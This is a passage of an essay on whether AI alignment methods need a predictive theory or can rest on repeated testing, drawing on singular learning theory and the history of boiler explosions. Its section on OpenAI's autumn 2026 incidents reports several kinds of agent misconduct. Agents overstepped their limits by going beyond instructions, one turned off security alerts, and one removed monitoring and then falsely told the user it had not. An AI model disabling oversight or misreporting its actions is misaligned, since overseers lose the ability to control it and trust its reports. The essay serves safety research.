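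LeCun's argument is weaker where failures are hard to notice or impossible to undo. He was defending neural networks, and anyone can count their errors on held-out data.

A more cautious approach is to test every new model and never extrapolate far. If a method has a 5% chance of breaking with each new generation of models, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least once over ten generations. If tests catch 90% of these breakdowns before release, the chance that at least one goes undetected falls to about 5%. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require an explanation of why the method works. But the 90% is also an extrapolation, because developers design tests around failures they have seen or imagined, and a more capable model may fail in a new way.

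Hoogland thinks evaluations alone "aren't going to be enough in the limit". The strictest version of this view is that nobody should trust a method when the stakes are high without a theory that predicts what it will do. Simon and colleagues do not go that far, but they want learning mechanics to provide rigorous foundations for safety work, and they note that a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly.

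The best argument for requiring a theory is that behaviour may change with no warning in earlier measurements. Hoogland works on singular learning theory, which treats training as idealized Bayesian inference and compares regions of possible weights by their "free energy", roughly

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest loss per example in the region, and λ measures the complexity of the solution found there. Training favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and a complex one has λ = 50 but a loss 0.01 lower. Training then favours the simple solution up to about 48,600 examples and the complex one after that. Tests at 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples would all be run on the simple solution and would not reveal the coming switch, but someone who knew the losses and complexities could predict it.

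Real networks learn by SGD rather than Bayesian inference, and Hoogland acknowledges that experiments are needed to check whether the predictions carry over. The strict view also sets a standard that nobody can meet yet, because no current explanation of an alignment method predicts in any detail how the method will fare in a much more capable model. For now, then, the view amounts to advice against using such models where the stakes are high.

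### What made boilers safer

Hoogland supports the case for theory with the history of steam engines. Engineers had been improving them by tinkering when, in 1817, a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich in England and killed ten people. By Hoogland's account, a parliamentary committee then recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and asked for long-term research. Thermodynamics followed within a few decades, and Hoogland thinks AI may need a similar theory to be safe. Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994) had already made the comparison for computers that control dangerous systems.

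The story is broadly right. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that a member named Harvey called for the inquiry because of the Norwich explosion, though he later put the deaths at eleven. The request for research is less certain. The recommendations in Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, an engineer's history from 1872, are practical: wrought iron, inspection and testing, and two safety valves set to open at a third of the test pressure.

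Harvey first blamed a boiler made of cast iron mixed with other metals. By July, according to Hansard, he was blaming the boiler's bad construction and a person who had persisted in loading the safety valve. He proposed registering every steamboat and having an engineer certify it before it carried passengers.

Thermodynamics would not have prevented any of this. Carnot's theory came seven years later, and an engineer cannot use it to work out how much pressure cast iron can bear. Design World lists rust as the most common cause of boiler explosions, and rust is a materials problem.

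Engineers also took useful precautions without knowing why boilers exploded. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes an early American committee that reached no definite conclusion about the cause but still recommended safety valves and testing. Wrong explanations lasted for decades. In 1872, The Manufacturer and Builder's *Fallacious Theories of Boiler Explosions* was still arguing against the idea that electricity caused them.

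The history therefore supports measurement at least as much as theory, but boilers were easier to test than AI models are. If a boiler's safety valves open at a third of the test pressure, normal use is milder than the test it has already survived. Alignment methods often face harder conditions in use than in testing, because developers test them on today's models in controlled settings and then rely on them in stronger models with more freedom to act. Boilers still had to be retested because rust could weaken them, and models that undergo further training need retesting too.

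Boilers also exploded one at a time, so engineers could learn from each accident. Even so, more than 2,000 Americans had died in steamboat explosions by 1838, according to Routledge's page for a book on the subject. The deaths led the federal government to fund its first technical investigation, which the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia carried out.

### OpenAI's incidents in autumn 2026

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that, in these tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done.

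*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Supporters of repeated measurement could point to this case, because OpenAI acted on its test results without needing a theory of what had gone wrong.

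In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating. That agent then falsely told the user that it had not.

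OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It is now developing evaluations of whether models tend to evade monitoring. Engineers usually develop tests for a failure after it has occurred. The news reports do not name the alignment methods OpenAI had used on these models, so the incidents are not evidence for or against any particular method's explanation.

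### What would raise confidence

If a method works on the next model, that alone is weak evidence for its explanation. Suppose success is 95% likely if the explanation is true and 50% likely if it is false. A success then raises confidence in the explanation from 50% to only about 66%. A more specific prediction is much stronger evidence if it comes true. The explanation might imply, for example, that removing one kind of training document will triple the rate of misbehaviour. If that result is nine times as likely under a true explanation as under a false one, observing it raises confidence from 50% to 90%.

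Developers should record the explanation's predictions, with numbers, before they train the model. They should also record where they expect the method to fail, since they can often check a predicted failure safely on a small model. Ord and colleagues value testable predictions because they help expose flawed arguments.

Disturbing the claimed mechanism is useful whatever the result. If a method is said to work by weakening a "misaligned persona" feature inside the model, researchers can strengthen that feature again after training. If the misbehaviour returns, the explanation gains support. If the model still behaves well, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete, as it was for batch normalization when researchers added noise to restore the shift. But the method has then worked without its supposed mechanism, which makes it more likely to hold if the explanation is false. Developers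 could therefore trust the method more despite doubting the explanation.

These tests apply only to the models they are run on, so researchers have to repeat them as models grow. They could measure misbehaviour in models of several sizes, use the explanation to forecast the rate in the next larger model, and compare the forecast with the result, much as developers do with scaling laws for loss. If the forecast is 0.5% and the measured rate is 2%, the explanation is incomplete or wrong, even if 2% is low enough to release the model. The developers would then have good reason to find out why the forecast was off before training a larger model.
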